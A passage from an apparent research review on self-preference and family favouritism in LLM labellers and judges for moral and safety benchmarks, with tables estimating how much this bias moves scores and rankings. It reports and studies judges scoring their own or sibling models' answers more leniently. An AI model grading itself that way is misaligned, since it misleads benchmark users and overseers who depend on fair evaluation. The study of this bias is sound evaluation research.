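|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind a "wrong" verdict (overlap) | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind a verdict on an excuse (overlap) | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails (agreement) | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.632 | 0.537 |
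| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something (agreement) | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.727 | 0.648 |

In the first row, the frontier models overlap with each other almost twice as much as models overlap with people. But the overlap among people is also low, at 0.420. The gap therefore comes mostly from the similarity of the models' reasons to each other, and much less from models differing from people more than people differ among themselves. A benchmark that takes its value tags or reasons from a model will probably inflate other models' scores much more than one that takes only verdicts.

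In one item, for example, a driver's excuse for not paying cash at a toll booth is having stolen the car. All the annotators and models reject the excuse, but two of the three annotators label it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labels it morally wrong. Every model therefore gets the verdict right whether the labels come from the annotators or a model, but none gets the reason right under the annotators' majority label, whereas all do under a model's label.

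*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found similar narrowness on 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Models also matched the spread of human judgments less closely when people disagreed more.

In a study of a subjective but non-moral task, a model scored much higher against labels from another family's model than against human labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers and models label themes in 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and COVID vaccines. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44 against the majority labels of five crowdworkers and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. If Llama had been a GPT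 model, this 18-point gain might have looked like strong family favouritism.

Part of the gain could come from noise in the human labels. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately at best, and noisy labels are hard for any model to match. But human review doesn't remove the problem if reviewers see a model's answer first. When Schroeder and colleagues showed other crowdworkers GPT-4's suggested labels, GPT-4's score against the resulting human majority rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers saw Llama's suggestions. Builders who ask people to check a model's labels should hide those labels until the reviewers have given their own.

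### Relatives compared with unrelated models

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing family effects on value labels, though it covers recognising values, not judging right and wrong. It gave models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of Schwartz's ten basic values each text expressed. Making the value tags in DailyDilemmas is the same kind of task.

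ValueLlama, a model that specialises in values, and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reference labels. Both labelled 43,165 texts and agreed on 14,516, about a third. For each value, the researchers kept 100 of the highest-scoring texts. Two people then labelled each of these texts, choosing from the ten values. At least one of them chose the reference label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%.

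Twenty models gave usable answers, and on average they matched the reference label 68.3% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues then compared the models' error profiles, which record how often a model mistakes each value for each of the others. The cosine similarity between profiles, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions, averaged 0.634 for models in the same family and 0.621 for models in different families. A difference at least this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.368).

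Most of the similarity between models' mistakes was common to all families, which is evidence against a large family effect. If each family had its own strong habits, such as reading concern for strangers (Universalism) as kindness to friends (Benevolence), its models' mistakes should resemble each other more than they resemble those of other families. Eight confusions recurred across models, but their severity varied greatly. One Qwen coding model labelled 80% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence.

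But the comparison doesn't show whether a labeller's relatives score higher, because it compares candidates with each other rather than with a particular labeller. Two models from the same family could have identical error profiles but make their mistakes on different texts. They could also share many rare mistakes without much effect on their overall profiles. The paper gives no interval for the difference of 0.013, so a modest family effect remains possible.

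Like the filter on the support tickets, the requirement that ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini agree makes such an effect harder to find, because it removes items on which only one of the two models showed a particular habit. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement favours clear examples.

The stability of the ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rank correlations with the full set were 1.000 on the 950 texts where at least one person confirmed the label and 0.994 on the 611 where both did, but both subsets keep the original labels. A label swap would score the models against the human labels on all 1,000 texts, including the 50 whose original label neither person confirmed.

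Other studies do find groups of similar models within some companies. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) had 21 models from six companies rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, from 0 to 4. In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. On a map of the ratings, models from the same company tended to be close together. OpenAI's models, except for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, formed the clearest group. They also gave especially low ratings to breaches of loyalty, and ratings of those breaches explained most of the variation along the map's main axis. If an OpenAI model labelled these scenes "wrong" or "not wrong", other OpenAI models would probably have their advantage on the loyalty items. The high within-family correlations in MM-MoralBench also suggest some family resemblance.

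One weakness is that Kirgis measured the companies' models in different ways. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, the rating came from the probabilities of the three most likely answers, and for the rest it was the average of ten replies. The published formula doesn't rescale the three probabilities to add up to one, so it gives slightly low ratings when other answers have some probability. This could make OpenAI's models look more alike than they are, but it can't fully explain their position, because xAI's models were rated the same way and ended up closer to the human ratings. Kirgis also reports no agreement rates, so the map can't be converted into benchmark points.

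In older studies, models from the same family do not always resemble each other. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car should spare. The GPT-4 models gave similar answers, but Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus answered very differently from Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The large Llama models answered much as people do, and the small ones did so less closely. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), two versions of GPT-2 closely resembled each other, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did not.

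Some models from the same family are less alike in their moral ratings than unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models from nine companies, including two from the same company, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5-Flash. Each model repeatedly chose between moral acts, and the researchers turned its choices into average ratings for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The two Qwen models' ratings differ by 11.6 points on average, compared with 7.6 for unrelated pairs. Of the 44 unrelated pairs, 37 have closer ratings than the two Qwen models, and the model closest to Qwen3-Max is Claude Sonnet 4.6.

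Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, looked for models whose answers to moral questions could come from the same underlying preferences. Seven models were consistent enough to compare, and only two, both Llamas, were from the same family. These two shared a type in fewer than a quarter of the simulated mixtures of answers, compared with an average of 30% for all pairs. But one Llama had 70 billion parameters and the other had one billion, so the difference in ability could easily have outweighed any similarity due to their shared family.

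The same problem affects the four Gemma models in Machidon's study. They agreed with one another on reasons less than the three unrelated frontier models did, in every row of the table. They also matched the human verdicts less often, at 78.5% to 85.9%. Weaker models choose more erratically, which lowers their agreement with all other models, including those in their own family. Low agreement among weak models from the same family therefore can't rule out a family advantage unless the analysis controls for ability.

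Models from the same family don't reliably behave alike outside morality either. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reran studies of opinion change and argument assessment with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model from each of five families. Only the two Mistral models consistently behaved alike.

How often two models agree may depend more on the kind of question than on which models are answering. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, compared the answers of five models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, on samples from four benchmarks, including MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas. They attribute most of the variation in agreement to the choice of benchmark. However, they were studying whether models cooperate with similar models, and did not test whether the two Google models agreed with each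 other more than other pairs did.

A family could also gain an advantage from the wording of the options, which candidates do read. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built 15,000 questions from Reddit posts asking for advice. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the possible actions, and many questions included actions from both. Four models asked to choose an action showed no systematic preference for either model's actions. This is reassuring, but each action in a question expressed a different value, so strong preferences among the values could easily have hidden a weak preference for one model's writing.

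### What an average can hide

In one analysis, Huang and colleagues counted how often each of the ten models they tested chose actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten values, then compared the resulting profiles. The profiles were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. For pairs of people, correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

But a correlation of 1.00 between profiles does not mean that two models give the same answers. Suppose two models each choose honesty over kindness in 50 of 100 dilemmas. If they choose it in opposite halves of the set, their profiles are identical and they disagree on every dilemma. The human results in the same study show how much averaging can hide. The average human profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model profile, even though individual people differed widely. (Some of that human variation is noise,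 because each person answered about 110 questions, while most models answered 75,000.)

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found the same problem with moral principles. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over six levels of severity and two presentation orders, all four models ranked the same principle first and the same one last. They concluded that averaging had created this apparently stable, shared ranking. A benchmark builder looking for a family advantage should therefore compare labels item by item rather than overall profiles.

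Even an item-by-item match rate can hide an advantage if most items are easy. Madur's five models, each from a different company, were unanimous on 79 of the 100 scenarios. The 21 disputed scenarios included ticking-bomb torture, harmless taboos and autonomous weapons. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much like kappa, was 0.78 on all 100 scenarios but only 0.08 on the disputed ones.

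Now add a sibling of one of the five models and use that model's verdicts as labels. On the 79 undisputed scenarios, the four unrelated models already match every label, so the sibling can't do better than they do. Any advantage has to come from the other 21. If the sibling scores two points higher overall than the average unrelated model, its advantage on the disputed scenarios is at least

0.02 / 0.21 = 0.095,

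or about 9.5 points. It is larger still if the sibling misses any of the 79.

The same advantage can therefore look negligible in the overall score and substantial on the items where the choice of labeller matters. A paper that reports only the two-point advantage would be accurate, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the labeller's family hardly affects contested moral questions.

The 9.5-point figure should also be read cautiously because the samples are small. Two points in a set of 100 scenarios is only two scenarios, and a match rate near one half on 21 scenarios has a 95% interval of about 21 points either way. Madur identified the disputed scenarios from the same five models' answers, so another panel would dispute somewhat different ones. A fair comparison would use models from outside the test to decide which items count as disputed.

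Extended reasoning slightly reduces disagreement between models, which leaves less room for a family advantage. When Madur turned it on, average agreement between pairs of models on the 21 disputed scenarios rose from 54% to 67%, but in four scenarios that had been unanimous, one model now gave a different answer. Across the whole set, disagreement between unrelated models fell from about 9.7% to 8.5%, so most of the room for a family advantage would remain in a benchmark with reasoning turned on.

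### The range the evidence supports

These disagreement rates limit the advantage. Even a sibling that matched every label could beat the average unrelated model only by the share of labels that the unrelated model missed. This share averages about 9.7 points for Madur's scenarios without extended reasoning and 8.8 points for the frontier models on Machidon's items. This is the limit that the bound D(2*p* − 1) sets for a single label swap, averaged over pairs of models. On the Reddit dilemmas that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, unrelated models disagreed more, so the ceiling is 23 to 37 points, depending on the pair. All these ceilings are a little lower in practice because labellers don't always repeat their own verdicts.

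The advantage is probably well below the ceiling for most families. A five-point advantage on Madur's scenarios would mean that models from the same family disagree with each other only about half as often as unrelated models do. Kirgis's map is consistent with that for OpenAI's models, but the error profiles of Chetvergov and colleagues show no sign of it, and neither do the Qwen and Llama pairs.

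For benchmarks with a similar mix of easy and disputed items, a reasonable working range for the advantage is therefore zero to about five points overall. With 21% of the items disputed, this is zero to about 24 points on those items. Zero comes from the studies that found no extra resemblance within families, and five is a judgement about how much resemblance they could have missed. Neither figure is an estimate from a label swap. The advantage could be above this range for successive versions of the same model and slightly negative for distantly related models.

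The evidence is thin enough that one good, inexpensive experiment could replace this range. Madur's 3,000 model calls cost about $30. At the same average price, a full cross of two models from each of five families, with each model answering 1,100 scenarios three times, would cost about $330.

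## How large the advantage is when models grade written answers

The working range of zero to five points for fixed labels doesn't apply to benchmarks that ask for written answers, where wording and tone can also affect the grade. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to these benchmarks, and five of them estimate the size of the advantage. They cover child safety, crisis support, medical caution, model personality and compliance with a developer's rules. Except for personality, which is mostly about style, these subjects are closer to moral judgement than the chat, maths and code used in most research on judges.

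### Judges that grade their own answers

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that involve an early risk to a child. Some prompts came from a child who had grown too attached to a chatbot, and others from someone who wanted help deceiving a child. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5, and a score of 1.7 or more counted as unacceptable. To look for self-preference, the researchers fitted a regression to 7,489 verdicts from individual judges, controlling for each judge's strictness and each candidate's general failure rate.

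When judge and candidate came from the same model family, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower (log-odds coefficient −0.350, p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). If unrelated judges would reject 30% of a model's replies, a related judge would reject about 23%. The paper gives no confidence interval. The p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.46 to −0.24 for the coefficient if the verdicts were independent. That is doubtful, because up to 15 verdicts concern the same prompt.

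The regression covers five candidates, which are the three judges, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2. Every "same-family" verdict is therefore a model grading its own reply, so the coefficient doesn't measure whether judges favour other models from their own family. It also averages over the three judges, so one judge could account for most of the effect. Each judge saw four similar replies that people had already marked as acceptable or unacceptable. These examples probably made the judges' standards more alike, and judges without them might favour themselves more.

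A much smaller medical study found almost the same coefficient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would notice the gap or ask a question rather than answer confidently. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50 conversations and then judged all 200 replies, giving 798 usable verdicts.

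GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. But GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge overall. After correcting for this, Afrasyab puts its advantage at 11 points instead of 16. The corrected advantage is 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude. In a regression, the GPT-5.5 coefficient was +0.52 on the log-odds of approval, with a 95% interval of −0.10 to +1.35, so the result for GPT-5.5 alone is uncertain. A single coefficient shared by all four models was +0.35, with an interval of +0.16 to +0.56, which excludes zero.

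As a further check, Afrasyab recalculated the shared coefficient for all 24 ways of assigning each candidate a different judge as its "own". The true assignment gave the most extreme result, for a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest this test can produce with four models.

The 11-point figures are a little high if all the models favour their own answers, because the correction treats the other three models as neutral. Double-centring the published approval rates and adjusting for four families gives an advantage of 8 points for GPT-5.5, 9 for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −1 for Claude, or about 5 on average.

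Some of this effect may come from badly formed items. Cutting a message in half sometimes left a question that a model could still answer, or a request to rewrite a text, and neither is a good test of caution about missing information. All four judges agreed on 88% of replies when important information was missing, but on only 56% when the task was rewriting or administration. Judges can favour their own replies only where they disagree with other judges, so the unsuitable items gave them more opportunities to favour their own.

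Two independent clinicians also rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They approved 52% and 70%, while GPT-5.5 approved 84%. GPT-5.5 was therefore more lenient than either clinician, but the 50 replies came from all four models, so this comparison doesn't show whether it was especially lenient toward its own replies.

### A one-point premium that is mostly leniency

The largest published figure comes from *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), a study of psychological safety. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 3,000 messages across 20 scenarios about mental health, companionship and coaching. All three then scored every message from 0 to 5 on a composite of empathy, crisis handling, boundaries and other qualities. Gemini's messages averaged 4.14 when Gemini scored them and 3.16 when the other two models did. The paper reports this difference,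 +0.99 before the averages were rounded, as Gemini's self-preference. By the same measure, GPT and Claude each scored −0.12, which the paper describes as mild self-criticism.

These are column contrasts, so they include each judge's general leniency. Gemini's average score over all 3,000 messages was 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT and 3.67 for Claude. Gemini therefore scored messages 0.70 points higher than the other two judges did on average, and subtracting this difference leaves only about 0.29 of its premium. Claude scored all messages about 0.64 points lower than the other judges did, but its own only 0.12 lower, so the same correction turns its apparent disadvantage into an advantage of about 0.52, the largest of the three. GPT's corrected advantage is about −0.05.

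Even the corrected figures may not represent favouritism. The published averages are enough to work out how each judge scored Gemini's messages and everyone else's:

| Judge | Gemini's messages | The other two models' messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.14 | 4.77 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.64 | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.68 | 4.17 | 1.49 |

All three judges scored Gemini's messages below the rest. Gemini marked them down by as much as GPT did, and Claude by more than twice as much. Claude may favour its own messages, penalise Gemini's style, or score weak and strong messages further apart than the other judges do.

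A psychologist who helped design the test scored 173 of the messages. On empathy, Claude's scores were on average 0.25 points lower than the psychologist's, and Gemini's were 0.59 points higher. On crisis handling, Gemini's were 1.89 points higher, though only about 11 messages were scored on it. This suggests that Gemini is too lenient in general. Splitting the comparison by the model that wrote each message would show whether either judge is less accurate on its own messages than on others.

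None of these figures has an uncertainty interval, and 3,000 messages from 20 scenarios carry much less information than 3,000 separate items would. The judges also agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 for the composite and 0.24 for empathy, but it was 0.80 for the simpler question of whether the user was in crisis.

### Judges that grade their siblings

Only two of the studies measure how judges treat other models from their own family. The larger, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.8, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided by majority vote whether each reply met a list of criteria, such as giving the number of a crisis line. The 25 models included the three judges and eight others from the same three developers.

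Rein and colleagues adjusted for each judge's leniency and each candidate's general performance, then measured the residual when a judge graded its own replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was +0.012 for Claude, −0.009 for Llama and −0.004 for Gemini. The paper gives no intervals, but all three values are smaller in size than the standard deviation of the residuals in the table, which is 0.016, and the largest residual is 0.058. With three judges, a residual is about two thirds of the underlying advantage, so Claude's advantage would be about 0.018, or just under two points on a 100-point scale.

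To test the siblings as well, the researchers rescored each of the 11 related candidates without the judge from its own family. This lowers every score, because a reply now needs the approval of both remaining judges. The size of the drop depends on which judge is removed. The 14 unrelated candidates lost an average of 0.076 without Llama, a lenient judge, 0.061 without Claude, and 0.023 without Gemini, a strict judge.

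These differences matter for Muse Spark 1.2, the Meta model with the highest score in the benchmark. It lost 0.069 when the Llama judge was removed from the panel, slightly less than the 0.076 that unrelated models lost. Comparing its loss with the average over all three removals, 0.053, would instead suggest favouritism of 0.016. None of the eight siblings lost over 0.002 more than unrelated models did when the same judge was removed.

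This is good evidence that belonging to the same model family as a judge hardly affected a candidate's score from the panel. It is weaker evidence about single judges, because one judge's vote in a panel of three matters only when the other two disagree. The Muse models may also be only distantly related to Llama 4. Neither test can detect an advantage that comes from the criteria themselves. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted most of the criteria, though clinicians reworded 88.5% of its drafts. Every judge used the same final list, so any benefit it gave Gemini candidates would remain no matter which judge was removed.

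A separate experiment in the same paper also found no favouritism towards models from the same family. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion, next to another model's reply that had met it, without naming either author. The models preferred the other reply 33.9% of the time when it came from a different family and 27.7% when it came from the same family.

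*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) also tested siblings, but mainly on style. Ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models answered 500 prompts. An annotator model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with one from GPT-4o and chose which showed more of a given trait, such as politeness or confidence. From 4,971 comparisons, the researchers scored the models on 40 traits from −1 to 1, then repeated the scoring with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the annotator. To remove general differences between the annotators, they subtracted the change in the scores of the three GPT models, which are related to neither annotator.

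After the swap, the Gemini models' scores fell by 0.025 on average and the Claude models' rose by 0.016. Both changes are in the direction that family favouritism predicts, but there are no intervals for the averages, and their meaning is unclear because the traits include both politeness and offensiveness. An annotator that favoured its own family would presumably raise its politeness scores and lower its offensiveness scores, and the two changes would cancel in the average.

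Scores on individual traits changed much more. Ignoring direction, the average change was 0.111 for the Gemini models and 0.073 for the Claude models, and 17 and 13 of the 40 changes, respectively, were statistically significant. The largest change was in giving conclusions without full reasoning. Relative to the GPT models, the Gemini models scored 0.54 higher on this trait with the Gemini annotator than with the Claude one. But the Claude models also scored 0.19 higher with the Gemini annotator, which is the opposite of what favouritism by the Claude annotator would produce. Much of this change probably comes from the two annotators reading the GPT answers differently, since those answers are the baseline for both comparisons.

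The results for politeness are more consistent with favouritism. The Gemini models scored 0.10 higher with the Gemini annotator, and the Claude models scored 0.18 higher with the Claude annotator. But Findeis and colleagues point out that the annotators may instead understand a trait differently, in ways that happen to match their own family's style.

The trait closest to moral content, "includes more ethical considerations", changed by no more than 0.01 for either family. This is only mildly reassuring because the models barely differed on that trait to begin with. Every model scored between −0.12 and 0.12 on it with both annotators.

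### When every candidate is a relative

If all the candidates come from one family, no amount of data can separate that family's advantage from the judge's leniency. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* illustrates the problem with 5,000 responses from five OpenAI models, which Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as actual or possible violations, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

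o3 was nearly 13 points more lenient than Claude, but only one point more lenient than Gemini. Either o3 has almost no family advantage and Claude is strict, or o3 is a strict judge that is more lenient toward models from its own family. Both explanations fit the flag rates equally well. o3 could also be lenient without being biased, because OpenAI trains its models to follow these rules and o3 may understand them better.

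The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.42. The pairs differed as follows, with kappas calculated from the published rates:

| Pair of judges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and Gemini | 76.8% | 0.50 |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |

Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of the responses. Their flag rates imply that Claude was the stricter judge on about 22.5% and o3 on about 10%. For example, o3 flagged a response about bank lending because it had no financial disclaimer, while Claude accepted it. Because o3 flagged 500 responses from its own model family that Claude accepted, it was not simply protecting that family. It could still have a milder preference, which would be easy to test by having the same three judges check Claude and Gemini responses against the same rules.

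### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the estimates on their original scales, so they should not be averaged. A positive number means that the judge favours its own family.

| Study | Judges and candidates | Items | Control for strictness | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | 3 judges; 5 candidates, including the judges | 500 prompts | Regression | +0.35 log-odds of an acceptable verdict (none published) |
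| Afrasyab | 4 judges; the same 4 candidates | 50 conversations | Regression | All models: +0.35 log-odds of approval (+0.16 to +0.56). GPT-5.5: +0.52 (−0.10 to +1.35) |
| Keeman and Keeman | 3 judges; the same 3 candidates | 3,000 messages in 20 scenarios | None as published | Gemini +0.99, GPT −0.12, Claude −0.12 on a 0–5 scale (none published). Corrected for leniency: +0.29, −0.05, +0.52 |
| Rein and colleagues | 3 judges; 25 candidates, including the judges and 8 siblings | 718 conversations | Additive model | Judges' own replies: Claude +0.012, Llama −0.009, Gemini −0.004 on a 0–1 scale (none published) |
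| Findeis and colleagues | 2 annotators; 10 candidates, including 7 siblings | 500 prompts | Comparison with GPT models | Gemini +0.025, Claude +0.016 on a −1 to 1 scale (none published) |
| *Stress-Testing Model Specs* | 3 judges; 5 OpenAI candidates | 5,000 responses | Not possible | None |

Adjusting all the figures for leniency removes part of the disagreement. Gemini's one-point advantage shrinks by more than two thirds, and Claude no longer appears to mark down its own answers. The remaining disagreement is between DistressBench, which found almost no advantage, and the two studies with coefficients of 0.35.

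Different scales don't explain this contrast. Claude Opus 4.8 met 71.4% of the weighted criteria in DistressBench. At that level, a coefficient of 0.35 would add nearly seven points to a judge's score for its own replies. The estimate for Claude was under two points, and those for Llama and Gemini were slightly negative.

The kind of decision the judge makes is a more likely explanation. In CAREBench, a judge decides how risky a whole reply is, and in the medical study it decides whether a reply is cautious enough. Both decisions let a judge apply its own standard for a good reply, which presumably also shaped the answer it wrote. DistressBench divides the decision into about ten narrow criteria per conversation, such as whether a reply names a crisis line, which leaves little room for interpretation. Still, Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on requirements that a program could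 check, so narrow criteria can't fully prevent it.

The average advantage was positive after adjustment in the three studies where judges graded themselves but no siblings, and close to zero in the two studies that included siblings. However, DistressBench also found almost no preference for a judge's own replies, so its low figures for siblings don't show that family matters less than identity. None of the six studies used Roytburg and colleagues' control for a judge's uncertainty, so some of the apparent self-preference may be guessing by unsure judges.

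When roughly 70% of replies pass, a model giving overall verdicts on its own replies could therefore plausibly pass about five to seven percentage points more of them than unrelated judges would. The same coefficient changes the pass rate less when nearly all or almost none of the replies pass. If unrelated judges would reject only 7% of a model's replies, the model itself would reject about 5%.

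There is no comparable estimate for siblings from overall verdicts on moral or safety questions, but Krishna-Kumar and colleagues already have most of the data for one. Their benchmark also scored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which are siblings of two of the judges. They could add those verdicts to the regression, with separate terms for a judge's own replies and its siblings' replies, to measure how much of the leniency extends to the rest of the family.

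## When the advantage changes a ranking

The choice of labeller can change which model comes first if it gives a model a five-point advantage and the best model leads by three points, but not if the best model leads by twenty.

### The reversal rule

Suppose candidate A would lead candidate B by *d* points under a labeller unrelated to both. A labeller from A's family gives A an advantage of *a* points, and one from B's family gives B an advantage of *b* points. A labeller's strictness moves both scores equally, so it doesn't change the lead. A's lead is therefore *d* + *a* under labels from A's family and *d* − *b* under labels from B's family. Labels from B's family reverse the order when *d* is smaller than *b*. The size of *a* doesn't affect whether the order reverses, because A's advantage only exaggerates the lead it already has.

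Readers of a benchmark usually see a published lead based on one labeller, but don't know *d*. How much of that lead they can rely on depends on which model is from the same family as the labeller.

| Labeller's family | A's published lead | Lead needed to survive an unrelated labeller | Lead needed to survive a labeller from B's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to both | *d* | any | more than *b* |
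| A's | *d* + *a* | more than *a* | more than *a* + *b* |
| B's | *d* − *b* | any | any |

The top of the working range for fixed moral labels is a five-point advantage for each family. With an advantage of that size, a GPT model that leads a Claude model by eight points under GPT labels would lead by three points under an unrelated labeller and trail by two under Claude labels.

The invented table of three families includes a six-point advantage for each and shows several reversals. Without the advantage, A would lead B by four points and B would lead C by four.

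| Labeller | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A (0.90) | B (0.80) | C (0.76) |
| B | B (0.82) | A (0.80) | C (0.72) |
| C | A (0.82) | C (0.80) | B (0.78) |

Each of the three labellers produces a different ranking. B comes first only under its own labels. Under C's labels, C passes B but stays below A, which is eight points better. A above C is the only order that holds under all three labellers.

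The medical study by Ansari and colleagues contains a real reversal, although its judges ranked written answers and the questions weren't moral. Across all eight judges, Claude Opus 5 had a mean position of 1.89 and GPT-5.6 Terra came second at 3.37, so Opus led by 1.48 positions. Terra placed its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did. That exceeds Opus's lead, so the rule predicts that Terra would rank itself first.

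The published figures are enough to prove that it did. Terra put its own answer above 93.7% of the competing answers, which gives it an average position of 1 + 7 × 0.063 = 1.44. Two answers can't share a position, so the averages for Terra and Opus must add up to at least 3. Opus therefore averaged 1.56 at best under Terra's judging.

Judges also favoured their siblings, so leaving each judge out of its own list of candidates would not have removed the problem. Let *s* be how many positions higher a judge places its own answer than judges from other families do, and *t* the same for its sibling's answer. Ansari and colleagues report that judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher on average, so (*s* + *t*)/2 = 1.27. The study's main figure of 1.22 positions compares each judge with all seven others, including the sibling, so *s* − *t*/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives about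 1.39 positions for a judge's own answer and 1.16 for its sibling's. Measured against a neutral judge, both would be about 0.3 lower, but judges would still favour their siblings roughly four fifths as much as themselves.

*ProactBench* (2026) tests whether models offer useful help that the user didn't ask for. A GPT-5.4 judge ranked its sibling GPT-5.5 first overall, while two judges from outside the GPT family ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. The comparison used only 50 dialogues, so chance could have produced the reversal. All three judges ranked GPT-5.5 first in a narrower category called Recovery, so that result is much more reliable than the overall ranking.

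The advantage matters little when *d* is large. Xu and colleagues found that their three translation models each ranked themselves first, but they still consider frontier models reliable for benchmarking open-source models if the difference in quality is large.

### What GPT-4o did in MM-MoralBench

MM-MoralBench allows a similar check on moral items. It shows a model a picture of an everyday scene with a line of dialogue in a speech bubble. The scenes are based on 116 short vignettes written by psychologists, each describing a violation of one of six moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty.

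Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten versions of each vignette, keeping the central event but changing the characters and the place. GPT-4o then turned each version into a description for an image generator and wrote two lines for the main character, one that fits the violation and one that doesn't. In the prompt's example, a boy ridicules a teammate who missed a goal, and the two lines are "Haha! You missed it!" and "Let's try again." For every scenario, three annotators chose the best combination from ten candidate images and pairs of lines.

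The 1,160 scenarios produce 4,640 items in three tasks, and the labels do not all have the same origin.

| Task | What the model decides | What fixes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Whether the behaviour is morally wrong | Which of GPT-4o's two lines is in the speech bubble |
| Classification | Which foundation the behaviour violates, if any | The psychologists' vignette |
| Response | Which of the two lines to say | Which line GPT-4o wrote as the acceptable one |

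GPT-4o therefore wrote the scenarios but never judged a finished item. Two of the three tasks still depend on whether its "acceptable" line really is acceptable. The annotators checked this, though some cases remain arguable. In one item, a man on a train says he will take the seat next to a woman, and the reference answer is "not morally wrong". Qwen3-VL-8B agreed. The version of that model that reasons at length decided that the man might be objectifying her, then answered "wrong".

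Each model's overall score is its average accuracy on the three tasks. GPT-5 came first (0.771), followed by GPT-4o (0.726), Gemini-2.5-Pro (0.710), Qwen2.5-VL-32B (0.699) and Gemini-1.5-Pro (0.672). Random guessing would score 0.381. GPT models took the top two places on scenarios that a GPT model wrote, which is reason to suspect some favouritism.

Yan and colleagues also found very high correlations between models from the same family, and suggest that models inherit their patterns of moral decisions, which could produce a family advantage. But the correlations compare scores by task and foundation, not answers to individual items. Nearly all the strong models do well on fairness and poorly on sanctity, so models from different families can also correlate highly. Across the nine published scores for tasks and foundations, GPT-4o correlates most strongly with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model from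 a different company, at 0.99, compared with 0.95 for GPT-5.

### Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini-1.5-Pro

Yan and colleagues checked for favouritism by building a second version of the benchmark with Gemini-1.5-Pro in place of GPT-4o and testing ten models on it. GPT-5 again came first, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.992. The researchers concluded that the benchmark resists what they call bias leakage.

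The overall scores allow a closer look. These are the five strongest models in the comparison:

| Model | GPT-made items | Gemini-made items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.771 | 0.729 | −0.042 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.710 | 0.694 | −0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.699 | 0.675 | −0.024 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.650 | 0.594 | −0.056 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.628 | 0.584 | −0.044 |

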